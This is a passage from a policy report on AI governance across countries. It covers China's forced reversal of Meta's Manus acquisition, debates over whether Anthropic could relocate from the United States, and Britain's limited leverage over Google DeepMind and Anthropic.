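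China had formally lost most of the usual means of controlling a company. The seller was Singaporean and the buyer American, as Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* notes. But the founders, Xiao and Ji, were willing to travel to Beijing, which gave officials power over two people Meta would have found hard to replace. If the two had stayed in Singapore, China would have needed another government's help to question or detain them.

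China could also claim an interest in the technology, because Manus's staff had developed much of it there before the move. Manus did not need its own language model for export rules to matter. In a digest accompanying Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026), the lawyer Zhan Kai said Manus had its own software for interpreting a user's request, planning the work, calling other programs and remembering earlier steps. Zhan thought China's list of restricted technology exports might cover some of this software, so moving the code to Singapore could have required permission. Another lawyer, Jason Jia, pointed to software that learns users' preferences, but acknowledged that a violation would be hard to prove.

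The formal order rested on China's 2021 investment rules, which cover direct and indirect foreign investment in China that affects national security. It is arguable whether they cover this deal. Buying a Singaporean parent company could count as indirect investment if the buyer also acquires a business in China. Manus had shut down most of its Chinese operations by then, but Meta's promise to end the rest implies that some remained. If a deal has already been completed, the rules let officials order the parties to dispose of shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before it.

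It is hard to tell which of these pressures persuaded Meta. Beijing could not threaten to shut down Meta's consumer apps in China, because it already blocks them. The travel ban probably mattered more, since Meta had paid largely for the team, and the team's leaders could not return to work. Tencent's other business in China also gave the company a strong reason to help Beijing find a solution.

Manus became independent about four months after China's order, whereas the United States had two Anthropic models shut off within hours. The American order only required one domestic company to turn off the models. China had to get a foreign owner to give up Manus after the purchase, and investors had to find the money to buy it back.

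### Approval for American money and limits on travel

Beijing may be extending its control from takeovers to ordinary investment. In April, Bloomberg reported that the government was considering a rule requiring Chinese AI companies to get approval before seeking American capital. According to Gordon's account of the report, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had received warnings.

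The evidence for this rule is much weaker than for the Manus order, which the government published. The Next Web notes that Reuters had not verified the report. Officials used the 2021 security review to block a complete takeover, and they could have done so whether or not they planned to screen smaller investments. The Next Web therefore goes too far in calling the Manus order the new policy's first enforcement.

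Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) reports that China's securities regulator has also tightened its treatment of "red-chip" structures, which many Chinese companies have used. In these structures, a holding company registered abroad owns the Chinese business and lists in Hong Kong. Founders could therefore find it harder to raise money through an offshore company, even if they have no plans to sell it to an American buyer.

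Reports of the travel ban on Manus's founders, and of the government's later plan to lift it, come from the Financial Times. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026) relays the newspaper's August report that Xiao had told employees he expected to return to Singapore soon. At that point, lifting the ban still needed final approval from regulators. Exit bans are common in Chinese investigations, so this one does not show that the government forbids AI researchers in general to leave.

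Reports of wider travel limits also rely on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some employees of the AI laboratory DeepSeek could not travel abroad freely. Advice to avoid one country is much milder than an exit ban, but researchers may not feel free to ignore it if their employer depends on the government's goodwill.

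### What China can see of the models it regulates

China has a separate system for monitoring AI services offered to its public. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the process. During an inspection, officials can require the company to explain the source, size and labelling of its training data and how the algorithm works.

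For these tests, technical guidance from February 2024 requires a company to prepare at least 2,000 questions for checking the model's answers, and at least 90% of the answers in a random sample must be acceptable. The company must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The main categories of risk include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. A model could pass and still be good at finding software flaws, so officials may learn little from the results about the dangers that worried the American government in Fable's case.

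The 2023 rules do not apply to research and development that a company has not offered to the public in China, so they allow a laboratory to train a powerful model, or use one internally, without registering it. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires at least a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Chinese officials may still learn about unreleased models in other ways, including through their contacts with companies.

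These rules depend on where the users are, not on where the company is based, so blocking Meta's purchase did little to help this kind of monitoring. It would help more if Manus returned to the Chinese market or moved more of its staff and computers back to China, where officials could inspect them under other laws.

### What China kept, and at what cost

China's clearest gain was bargaining power. It showed other founders that a foreign headquarters might not be enough to let them sell to an American company. Wendy Chang of MERICS, a German research institute on China, saw the case as a sign that Beijing would no longer tolerate companies getting round its rules. Even before the April order, Xue Gong wrote that Southeast Asia was no longer a "low-risk 'buffer zone'" for Chinese technology companies (Gong (2026), in *The Double-edged Sword of China’s Export Control Application in Southeast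 Asia*).

By cancelling the sale, China kept only some of Manus's technology from Meta. Meta had owned Manus for about five months before it cut off the Manus staff's access to Meta's systems, and Meta's engineers could have learned a good deal in that time. Deleting users' data does not remove that knowledge. China did prevent Meta from owning Manus's future work, and some of the founders' later improvements may benefit Chinese investors and customers. The effect on the American lead in frontier models is probably small, because Manus was already using Western models.

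There is little sign that blocking the sale improved monitoring. Officials questioned the founders about investment rules, and the published accounts of the settlement mention no safety tests or regular inspections. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reported in *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* that regulators assured Manus its operations would be unaffected once it had separated from Meta. This suggests they cared more about who owned the company than about how its AI agents behaved.

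Chinese officials say their aim is to enforce the law. The Commerce Ministry repeated on 2 April that it supports international business and technological cooperation if companies follow the proper procedures (Xinhua, *China's commerce ministry comments on Meta's acquisition of Manus*, 2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition* that the decision did not prohibit AI companies from going abroad. However, founders cannot easily tell from a one-line order which foreign expansions are acceptable. MERICS's *China Essentials* (2026) interpreted the investigation as evidence that Beijing feared an exodus of AI technology. Gordon thought Manus itself might not be especially strategic and that its obvious attempt to become Singaporean may have provoked the government.

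The immediate financial cost to Manus looks smaller than many observers expected. On 8 October its parent company announced it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also taking part (AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026)). Manus's annualised revenue had reportedly reached about $500 million by June, five times its level when Meta bought the company. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026) cites an earlier report that the company had sought a valuation of $4 billion, double what Meta paid. Meta lost a fast-growing business, and investors who bought it back at around the old price may have done well.

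Manus was unusually successful, though, and a weaker start-up might not have found buyers willing to replace an American owner. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) warns that the ruling also affects American venture capital funds and other institutions that invest in companies with Chinese origins. These investors may demand a larger share of a company, or refuse to invest, if Beijing can cancel a sale after it closes. Gordon links China's earlier sudden interventions, against the financial company Ant Group in 2020 and the ride-hailing company Didi in 2021, to a chill in the technology industry that lasted for years.

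Founders who stay in China have less access to American capital and chips, but those who start there and move abroad later risk an investigation when they try to sell their companies. Gordon expects some to start their companies abroad instead. Beijing has made it harder for companies with staff and technology in China to leave, but a founder who has not yet hired anyone there can still leave easily.

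## Proposals to move Anthropic out of the United States

China got Manus back after the company had moved to Singapore, but an American frontier laboratory would probably not manage to leave in the first place. In 2026, German and Austrian politicians proposed that Anthropic move to Europe, or at least put part of its business there. The proposal raised the question of whether a frontier laboratory can leave the United States at all.

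### Invitations from Berlin and Vienna

Talk of Anthropic leaving the United States began after the Pentagon's dispute with the company in February. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, the policy writer Anton Leicht described Europeans on social media, and increasingly people in senior positions, imagining that Anthropic "might just up and leave".

Matthias Mieves formally proposed the idea in March. He is the digital policy spokesperson of the Social Democrats, the junior party in Germany's government. In a letter to Chancellor Friedrich Merz and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, he asked them to offer Anthropic a base in a city such as Berlin, Paris or Munich. He also called for European investors, including pension funds, to put money into the company, and for the Commission and leading European countries to guarantee that they would work with it.

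Mieves told the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that Anthropic's concern for the individual suited European law. He admitted that the plan would probably fail and said he had proposed it because Europe needed to think bigger. Daniel Abbou, who heads a German AI industry association, liked the idea but considered it unrealistic because Anthropic depends on American investors and cloud companies. He preferred a joint laboratory in Europe that would give European researchers a reason to stay.

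A second invitation followed the export-control letter that shut off two Anthropic models in June. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to the Commission proposing "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) notes that he did not say whether he meant a subsidiary, a shareholding or a looser arrangement. A report carried by Euronext quotes his warning that Europeans might remain "mere administrators of decisions made elsewhere". The published accounts of both invitations mention investment, access and shared values, but no power to inspect or stop Anthropic's models.

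Leicht had suggested Canada and Europe as the core of a coalition to attract American laboratories. But Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that relying too heavily on certain models was the problem, and that countries should "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported that Canadian and European policymakers took the order as proof that they needed their own AI.

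Anthropic did not publicly take up either invitation. Leicht, who wants allied countries to host more of the American laboratories' work, thought that public offers would hurt the company. They would give Anthropic no bargaining power, because the administration knew the company could not leave. Anthropic would also have to refuse publicly to avoid looking disloyal, which could rule out quieter cooperation later.

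### How the American government could stop a departure

In Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, Anders Woodruff considers a company that wants to escape the American government's control entirely. Moving its headquarters abroad would not achieve this if the company still rented computers from Amazon or Google, because the government could give orders to those suppliers. The company would have to move its chips, money, staff and intellectual property, including its model weights.

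| What has to move | How the government could stop it | Limits of that power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Refuse an export licence | The company could try to buy new chips for a site abroad |
| Money | Freeze assets and block payments | The president must identify a threat from abroad |
| Model weights | Require an export licence or block the transfer | The weights are files and easy to copy |
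| Staff | Prosecute managers who arrange an illegal move | Individuals can still emigrate with their own savings |

The government's power over chips comes from the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department also used in June. Under these rules, a company that ships its own machines to a new site abroad is exporting them even if it sells nothing. The government has already used the rules to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from American products.

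Woodruff relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to restrict the flow of money. The Act lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A departing laboratory would almost certainly need a foreign bank, landlord or supplier, so some of its transactions would involve a foreign interest.

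The requirement of a foreign threat is harder to meet, because the president would be acting against an American company over its own decision to move. Woodruff expects the government to argue that frontier AI outside American control is the threat. He also thinks the ruling against President Trump's tariffs would not prevent this use of the act, because a tariff is a tax, whereas here the government would be prohibiting transactions. The argument is reasonable, but no court has considered it in a case about a laboratory leaving the country.

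Neither power needs a new vote in Congress, and violations can lead to prison. Woodruff believes that nationalising a laboratory would need such a vote, so the president could stop a laboratory from leaving well before having the legal authority to take it over.

One reader objected that export controls did not cover model weights. The June letter showed that the government is willing to apply those controls to a model. The government would have a stronger case against a departing laboratory than it had for cutting off Anthropic's customers, because sending weights to a data centre in Munich is a transfer, and the customers never received the weights.

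### Leaving secretly or leaving everything behind

A company that expected the government to intervene might try to leave the country secretly. Woodruff considers this practically impossible. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the move. Smugglers typically move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier laboratory would need to move millions out of a few large buildings. Banks, shipping companies and cloud providers would also be breaking the law if they helped.

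Weights would be much easier to smuggle than chips. Woodruff answers that the theft would become apparent later, because a highly capable model would appear without the long training run needed to produce it. That might expose the company, but it would not recover the weights.

The staff could instead abandon the company's assets and start again abroad. Woodruff thinks a laboratory that did this would fall behind its competitors unless it was already far ahead. It would lose its weights, code, American bank accounts and data centres. Washington could also press chipmakers to refuse the company's new orders by threatening their access to American equipment and software. Most large international banks do business in the United States, so they would probably refuse to deal with the company too.

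Losing the weights may matter less than Woodruff assumes. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the closed ones, so a team starting again could build on one of them. But it would still need enormous numbers of chips to train a better model and serve customers, and Europe is weakest in chips.

### Anthropic's chips and Europe's

Leicht compared the chips available to Anthropic with those in Europe's public system. In March 2026 the company had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming into service at Project Rainier, a group of American data centres. EuroHPC, the network of publicly funded European supercomputers, had roughly 57,000 AI accelerators, about a seventeenth as many.

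The ratio is rough because the chips differ in speed, and it leaves out private data centres in Europe, which a relocated Anthropic could try to rent. But the public supercomputers already have users, and Anthropic would need to match what OpenAI and Google were building in the United States. Leicht concluded that even if Europe started at once, it would be years too late.

Anthropic's later deals have mostly strengthened his argument. In April Anthropic announced that it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips and committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's technology over ten years. The table compares the capacity in that deal with the main European and Canadian projects. Capacity is usually measured by the electrical power a data centre can use, and a gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

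| Project | Size | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New Amazon capacity for Anthropic | Up to 5 GW | Nearly 1 GW due by the end of 2026 |
| Fluidstack supercomputer in France | 1 GW | Still a memorandum of understanding in March 2026 |
| EU "AI gigafactories" | Not yet fixed | Expected to open in 2028 at the earliest |
| Volta data centre in Norway | 0.133 GW | Agreed for six years |
| Anthropic's Canadian plans | "Gigawatts" | Hiring staff in August 2026 |

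Verdict, a technology news outlet, put the Norwegian deal at $10 billion and cited a Bloomberg report that the unnamed customer was Anthropic. The Norwegian site would have less than 3% of the capacity in the Amazon agreement. The Canadian plans could make a much larger difference, but *Anthropic wants to add ‘gigawatts’ of AI compute in Canada* (Hemmadi, 2026) bases its account of them on job advertisements. The company confirmed the advertisements but did not explain its strategy, according to BetaKit's *Anthropic job posting suggests it’s eyeing Alberta for data centre buildout*.

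Anthropic has also spread its purchases among more suppliers, but this does little to free it from American control. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its main cloud suppliers, and reports deals for up to $120.5 billion of compute from Musk's SpaceX. The chips come from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, all American companies. Anthropic is starting to set up its own data centres, but other companies will provide the buildings and power, and it will lease the compute from them.

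Anthropic rents most of its computers, so it could not ship them abroad even if the government allowed it. Its contracts would also make leaving expensive. According to the research group Epoch AI, lenders have provided roughly $35 billion to buy Google's chips for Anthropic's use, and Broadcom has agreed to support much of that financing if Anthropic stops paying. Leaving abruptly would therefore hurt large American companies and investors, who would have good reason to ask Washington to prevent it.

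### The argument from capital markets

Leicht also argued that a move would complicate Anthropic's plans to go public. In March the company was preparing to sell shares and wanted to do so before OpenAI. If it moved, it would have to reassure investors again and list on a smaller stock exchange. Leicht doubted that it would give up a New York listing for "a lukewarm listing in late 2027" in London.

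Anthropic stayed with the American market. Its October filing includes an application to list on Nasdaq in New York. Leicht's argument predicts this, but a company that never wanted to leave would have done the same.

The need for new capital is a weaker obstacle than it was in March. Mowshowitz calculated from the filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. At the price of the Norwegian deal, $131 billion would pay for a substantial amount of compute, about 1.7 GW over six years. But the company has already promised several times that sum to its suppliers, and the president could try to freeze the money if Anthropic left. Anthropic would also have to find sites and electricity while its rivals kept building.

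Shareholders would have little direct power to keep Anthropic in the country because the founders' special share will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Investors could still sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise more money.

### Whether Washington would use its powers

Woodruff expects Anthropic's departure to cause the kind of uproar that would follow if the weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin announced a move to Canada. The administration calls AI dominance a national security matter, and Congress has supported limits on chip sales to foreign countries. Some readers were less sure, pointing out that the same administration had allowed Nvidia to sell chips to China and American companies to build data centres in the Middle East.

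Woodruff treated this as weak evidence that the government might be more permissive than he thought. He replied that chip sales bring profits and jobs to American companies, and that the government can tighten the rules again later. It would be much harder to bring back a laboratory that had left. The June order also supports his view, because an administration that threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties over a jailbreak would be unlikely to let the whole company leave.

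If Anthropic moved to a friendly country, the US government might respond less harshly, but it would probably still respond. Woodruff notes that the United States has pressed allies to enforce its chip controls against China and has used sanctions to make European companies follow its policy on Iran. He expects the government to target the company's leaders and its access to American services, to limit the damage to relations with the host country.

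### Moving a piece at a time

A laboratory could try to avoid a confrontation by expanding abroad slowly. Anthropic already had six European offices by May 2026, with about 200 staff in London, and planned to triple its international workforce, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office* (2026). Hemmadi reports that it was also seeking staff to work on compute in Australia and Japan.

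Woodruff predicts that even a gradual departure would provoke a substantial backlash. The reports on these projects mention no objection from the US government, which suggests that it tolerates ordinary expansion. This is weak evidence of how it would react to a departure, because Anthropic is building far more capacity at home than abroad. In November 2025, for example, it announced $50 billion of data centres in Texas, New York and other American locations (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025)). Officials might start to object if a company kept more than about half of its compute abroad, which was the limit under a Biden administration rule that has since been rescinded.

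Another reader pointed out that the location of today's chips will matter less over several years, because laboratories will install newer ones. If most of the new data centres were abroad, moving would cost less. Woodruff replies that American controls on chipmakers would still apply, so Washington could cut off the supply once it realised what was happening. Local opposition could also slow construction abroad. BetaKit cites polling in which more than two thirds of Canadians opposed data centres near their homes, and in August Alberta's utilities regulator rejected a 1.4 GW power plant linked to a possible data centre.

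Much of the planned foreign capacity seems to be for running finished models. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon provides for this in Asia and Europe, and Anthropic was hiring engineers for the same work in Canada. Training a new model abroad would be a bigger change, since the weights would be created outside the United States. American officials would need the host country's help to inspect the data centre, but they could still order managers in San Francisco to stop the training run from there. A company could easily avoid a rule about training inside American data centres by training abroad, but it would be much harder to avoid a rule that applied to American companies' training runs anywhere.

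### New laboratories founded by former staff

People can leave the country even if their company cannot. The founders of Mistral, a French AI company, came from Meta and Google DeepMind, and the American government did not try to stop them. The United States has no equivalent of the exit ban that China placed on Manus's founders. An order that denied foreign staff access to their employer's models would give some of them a reason to leave.

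Woodruff accepted that American staff could join foreign companies but doubted that they could catch up without their old employer's weights, money and chips. Mistral has not overtaken the leading American laboratories, which is consistent with his view. However, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a company that now competes with it. Their success shows that a small group with enough backing can reach the frontier within a few years. It does not show that a team could do the same in Europe, because Anthropic's founders had American investors and cloud providers.

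The most realistic way for frontier work to leave the United States is probably for founders to start new companies abroad. This would be hard to connect to any particular regulation, because founders choose a location for many reasons and a company that does not yet exist cannot threaten to leave.

### Which threats to leave are empty

Woodruff concludes that laboratories cannot use relocation as a bargaining chip. The evidence supports him when relocation means leaving the United States completely. In the moving-cost model, leaving would cost a laboratory so much that even expensive federal rules would not make it worthwhile. The government can raise that cost further at any time.

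Threats that stop short of moving the whole company are more believable. A laboratory can put its next data centre in Canada, hire more people in London or delay a product. Anthropic's 2025 warning that energy shortages might push American developers overseas is credible if it refers to new data centres, but much less so if it refers to the whole company. Officials who hear such a threat should ask which part would move and whether the proposed rule would still apply to it.

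The conclusion also applies only to the American federal government. Export controls do not stop a company from moving from California to Texas, so they do not help a state keep its laboratories. Britain and France lack Washington's control over chips and international payments, and a start-up anywhere has less to lose by moving. The fear that frontier laboratories will leave is therefore a weak reason for Congress to reject rules on them, but smaller governments have more cause to worry about losing a young company.

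Woodruff mentions democratic decline and the political abuse of government power among the reasons a company might want to leave. Controls that stop a laboratory from escaping a safety law would also stop it from escaping an order to remove its safeguards. Leicht wants allied democracies to host a sizeable minority of American laboratories' compute and business, partly as insurance against this.

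For now, foreign governments courting Anthropic can expect to win little more than offices, research teams and data centres. These may give them some leverage of their own, but the headquarters and most of the compute will stay in the United States. Even to attract these parts, a host would have to make concessions. Leicht's list of what it should offer includes government contracts, investment from public funds, competitive corporate taxes, faster permits for data centres and exemptions from copyright and data protection law. The exemptions would have to let laboratories train at least as freely as they can in America, so a European government would be giving up some of its own rules to host part of a company that would still be subject to US government authority.

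## Britain: DeepMind under a foreign owner

Britain already has more of a frontier laboratory than Berlin or Vienna could expect to get from Anthropic. Google DeepMind was founded in London and still has its headquarters there, but Google has owned it since 2014. Its history shows how much a government can get from hosting the headquarters of a foreign-owned laboratory.

### From a London start-up to a division of Google

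Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. The company first worked on systems that play games because, as Ritchie and colleagues explain, games offer well-defined problems in a controlled environment. Google bought it in January 2014, after Facebook reportedly broke off talks in 2013. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* gave the price as $400 million, and other reports put it as high as $650 million.

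As part of the sale, Google reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee its use of AI. Neither company would say who sat on the board, so outsiders could not tell whether it had ever changed a decision. The British government was not a party to the agreement and could not enforce it. California's later agreement with OpenAI was much stronger, because the attorney general signed it and can take a dispute to court.

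DeepMind's leaders later sought more independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had negotiated for years over a separate legal structure. One idea was to use a structure common to nonprofits, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks without agreeing. It was entitled to refuse as the owner, and the laboratory's location in London gave British ministers no say in the decision.

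In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its AI laboratory in Mountain View, California. The combined laboratory builds Gemini, Google's main family of models. Its researchers remained split between two continents, which complicated decisions and frustrated staff in both places, according to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

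### Whether Britain should have blocked the sale

Hogarth's view that smaller countries should protect their own AI companies implies that Britain should have blocked Google's purchase of DeepMind. If DeepMind had stayed independent, Britain would have been its home state, and no foreign owner could have rejected the founders' plans for its governance. Britain would also have had a leading laboratory of its own when it negotiated with other governments about AI.

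The usual defence of the sale is that DeepMind owes its success to Google's money and compute. After the sale, DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go. Frontier research has since become far more expensive. Google has said it will spend up to $205 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone, far more than any British owner could have spent.

But a laboratory can get compute without selling itself. Anthropic rents it from Amazon and Google, which have also invested in the company. DeepMind would have struggled to get similar terms in 2014, when investors had seen few useful products from this kind of research. Investors are now much more willing to fund it. David Silver, a distinguished researcher in DeepMind's London office, left in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round of funding. That is well above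 the highest reported price for DeepMind. DeepMind might therefore have stayed independent if it had survived until investors became interested, though it would probably have grown more slowly.

Ministers might not have been able to block the sale anyway. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, they could intervene in a merger on national security grounds, but usually only if the target had more than £70 million of British turnover or the deal created or enlarged a market share of at least 25%. DeepMind was a research company with little to sell, so it probably met neither test. The danger was also not obvious to politicians. As late as 2018, a House of Lords committee on AI concluded that the technology's real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligence.

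British ownership would probably have done little for safety at the time. In 2022 the government's policy was still to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", so officials had no plan to inspect how a laboratory trained its models. The argument for blocking the sale is therefore stronger on grounds of wealth and influence than on grounds of safety.

### What hosting DeepMind has given Britain

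The best-supported benefit to oversight is access to skilled people. Britain's AI Security Institute hired leading researchers from DeepMind and other laboratories, which helped companies to trust it, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. CEPA does not say how many came from DeepMind, but the institute can presumably recruit experienced researchers more easily if they already live in London.

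DeepMind's presence also helps other British companies find staff. Simon Bouton, a DeepMind executive for 13 years, was reportedly planning to join CuspAI, a start-up in London. But several of DeepMind's senior staff have left Britain for California.

Google's jobs and offices are easy to confirm. It has been in the King's Cross district since 2016, and in November 2026 it announced a plan to buy a building there, 6 Pancras Square (Alessi (2026), in *We’re expanding our London home in King's Cross*). The value to the taxpayer is less clear, because a laboratory that works mainly for its parent does not sell its research at a market price. Its taxable profit therefore depends partly on what the parent pays for that research.

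DeepMind also lets the institute test models before release, but so do OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, whose headquarters are in the United States. Britain therefore does not need to host a company's headquarters to get this access. Hosting DeepMind's may have made the arrangement easier to reach, but nobody has published evidence of that.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

A disagreement in 2025 tested Britain's influence over the laboratory. In late March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a developer's description of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised the White House in July 2023 to publish a report on every major public model more powerful than the best then available. Google had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges to governments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

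About three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page model card, which one expert on AI governance called "meager". On 28 April, when people had been using the model for more than a month, it added a 17-page document with details of particular tests. According to TIME, the document concluded that the model showed "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google mentioned outside testers in the document but did not name them.

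In an open letter on 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its pledges (Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, whose signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne. The signatories objected to the late publication and to Google's failure to say whether the AI Security Institute had tested the model.

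Google replied that it had shared the model with the institute and with outside experts, including the testing companies Apollo Research and Dreadnode. It had earlier told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". The reply explains who tested the model but is less convincing on the delay, because customers and independent researchers cannot use test results that a company has not published. Google had called the first version a "preview", but this did little to reduce any risk because the public could already use it.

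Neither the letter nor the pledges had legal force. A parliamentary committee could have gone further by summoning DeepMind's managers and demanding documents. These powers work best on people in Britain. In 2018 a House of Commons committee investigating Facebook made an American software executive visiting London hand over internal Facebook documents, which he had obtained through a lawsuit in California. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stayed abroad and declined to appear. Even in Britain the threat of punishment is fairly weak, because the Commons last fined someone in 1666.

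No parliamentary committee could have ordered Google to publish a safety report or withdraw the model. Parliament could have passed a law requiring such reports from every company that offers a frontier model in Britain, wherever the company is based, but it had not. California's SB 53 now requires Google to publish such reports, although Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, is based in London.

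### What Britain could do about such a sale today

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* would give ministers much more power if a foreign company tried to buy a young DeepMind now. The review would go as follows:

1. A buyer that wants more than 25% of a company in a listed sector must notify the government and wait for approval before completing the deal, as the law firm Shoosmiths explains in *National Security & Investment Act (updated)*. AI is one of 17 listed sectors.
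2. Officials review the notification and clear most deals within 30 working days.
3. If they suspect a risk to national security, the minister can "call in" the deal for a full assessment.
4. The minister then clears the deal or makes a final order, which can impose conditions on it, prohibit it or unwind it.

DeepMind's lack of revenue would no longer matter, because the Act has no minimum turnover, according to the law firm Michelmores. Another firm, Ashurst, notes that British buyers face the same review as foreign ones, and that a buyer that fails to make a required notification can face criminal penalties. Louise Haigh, the Minister for the Cabinet Office, has been responsible for the decisions since July 2026 (White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026)).

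A complete ban would still be unlikely. In the year to March 2026, officials reviewed 1,220 notifications and called in about 54 of them (4.4%). RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* reports that ministers made nine final orders that year and prohibited only one deal, by a Chinese-backed buyer. Officials also scrutinise American buyers, and buyers with American links accounted for 23% of the cases called in.

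Ministers are more likely to impose conditions on a sale. In 2025, for example, they let a buyer acquire Oxford Nanoscience but required it to keep manufacturing in Britain and supplying customers from there. For a company like DeepMind, they might ask the buyer to keep research teams in London, protect the model weights or let the AI Security Institute test new models. They might also turn a promise like Google's to set up an ethics board into a legal duty. But each condition would have to be a necessary and proportionate response to a national security risk, so wanting to keep jobs or a famous company in Britain would not be enough.

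The power must also be used at the right moment, but a government reviewing a start-up's sale has to guess what the company will be able to build ten years later. Conditions that seem sensible at the time may miss the dangers that matter most. Ministers also cannot use the Act to correct the 2014 decision, because they can call in only deals that took place on or after 12 November 2020.

The UK government plans to narrow the AI category. Ministers said in March, in the consultation response *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), that the category would cover companies that create or modify AI systems and exclude most that only use them. A frontier laboratory would remain covered. The change needs further legislation, which Parliament had not passed by late September.

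### How control moved to California in 2026

DeepMind changed leaders in 2026 but kept the same owner and official headquarters. On 5 August Google announced that Hassabis would step down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, and now reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

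Kavukcuoglu had already moved from London to Mountain View, and oversight of Gemini had moved with him (Constantin, 2026, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*). Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important project on AI coding, also moved from Britain to California. Hassabis remains in London to work on strategy, and Google says the city is still an important hub for its AI work.

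The Straits Times attributes the move to competition with Anthropic and OpenAI and to the difficulty of running one laboratory from two continents. Google was months late with its most powerful model and had lost several leading researchers. British regulation does not appear to have caused the move, since Britain had no law on training frontier models. Its light regulation was not enough to keep control of the laboratory in London.

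The move also reduced what Britain could do in a future dispute. A parliamentary committee can still summon Hassabis, but the manager who decides when to release Gemini is now in California. The National Security and Investment Act would not have helped, because it covers changes in who controls a company or its assets, and an owner does not change that control by transferring managers between its own offices.

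In late August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was also moving a team of roughly 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some people at the company worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. OpenAI must notify California before it changes the authority of its safety committee, but Britain never obtained a similar promise from Google.

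## Britain: courting Anthropic and testing its models

In 2026, the year Google moved control of Gemini to California, the British government tried to bring more of Anthropic to London. At the same time, its AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's models before release, so the case is a fair test of whether a larger local presence gives a host state better access to what a laboratory is building.

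### What Britain offered and what it got

Britain's efforts to attract Anthropic followed the company's dispute with the Pentagon. In April, officials at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology were working on proposals for a larger London office and a dual stock listing, which would let investors trade Anthropic's shares in London as well as New York. Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London* attributes this to the Financial Times. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, had also reportedly written to Amodei encouraging the company to expand.

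Later that month Anthropic announced new office space near King's Cross for 800 people, about four times its London staff. The government's offer probably did not cause this. A lease of that size presumably takes longer to negotiate than the few weeks between the two reports. Rowan Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House told Shehadi (*Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute*) that the expansion would probably have happened within a few years anyway, because of the city's skilled workers and Britain's lower corporation tax. Wilkinson thought the Pentagon dispute might have sped it up, and wondered whether Anthropic was signalling its displeasure to the Trump administration.

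Anthropic instead applied to list in New York. A London listing would have subjected the company to British investor disclosure rules. Those rules cover financial information, so Britain lost some stock exchange business but little oversight of AI models.

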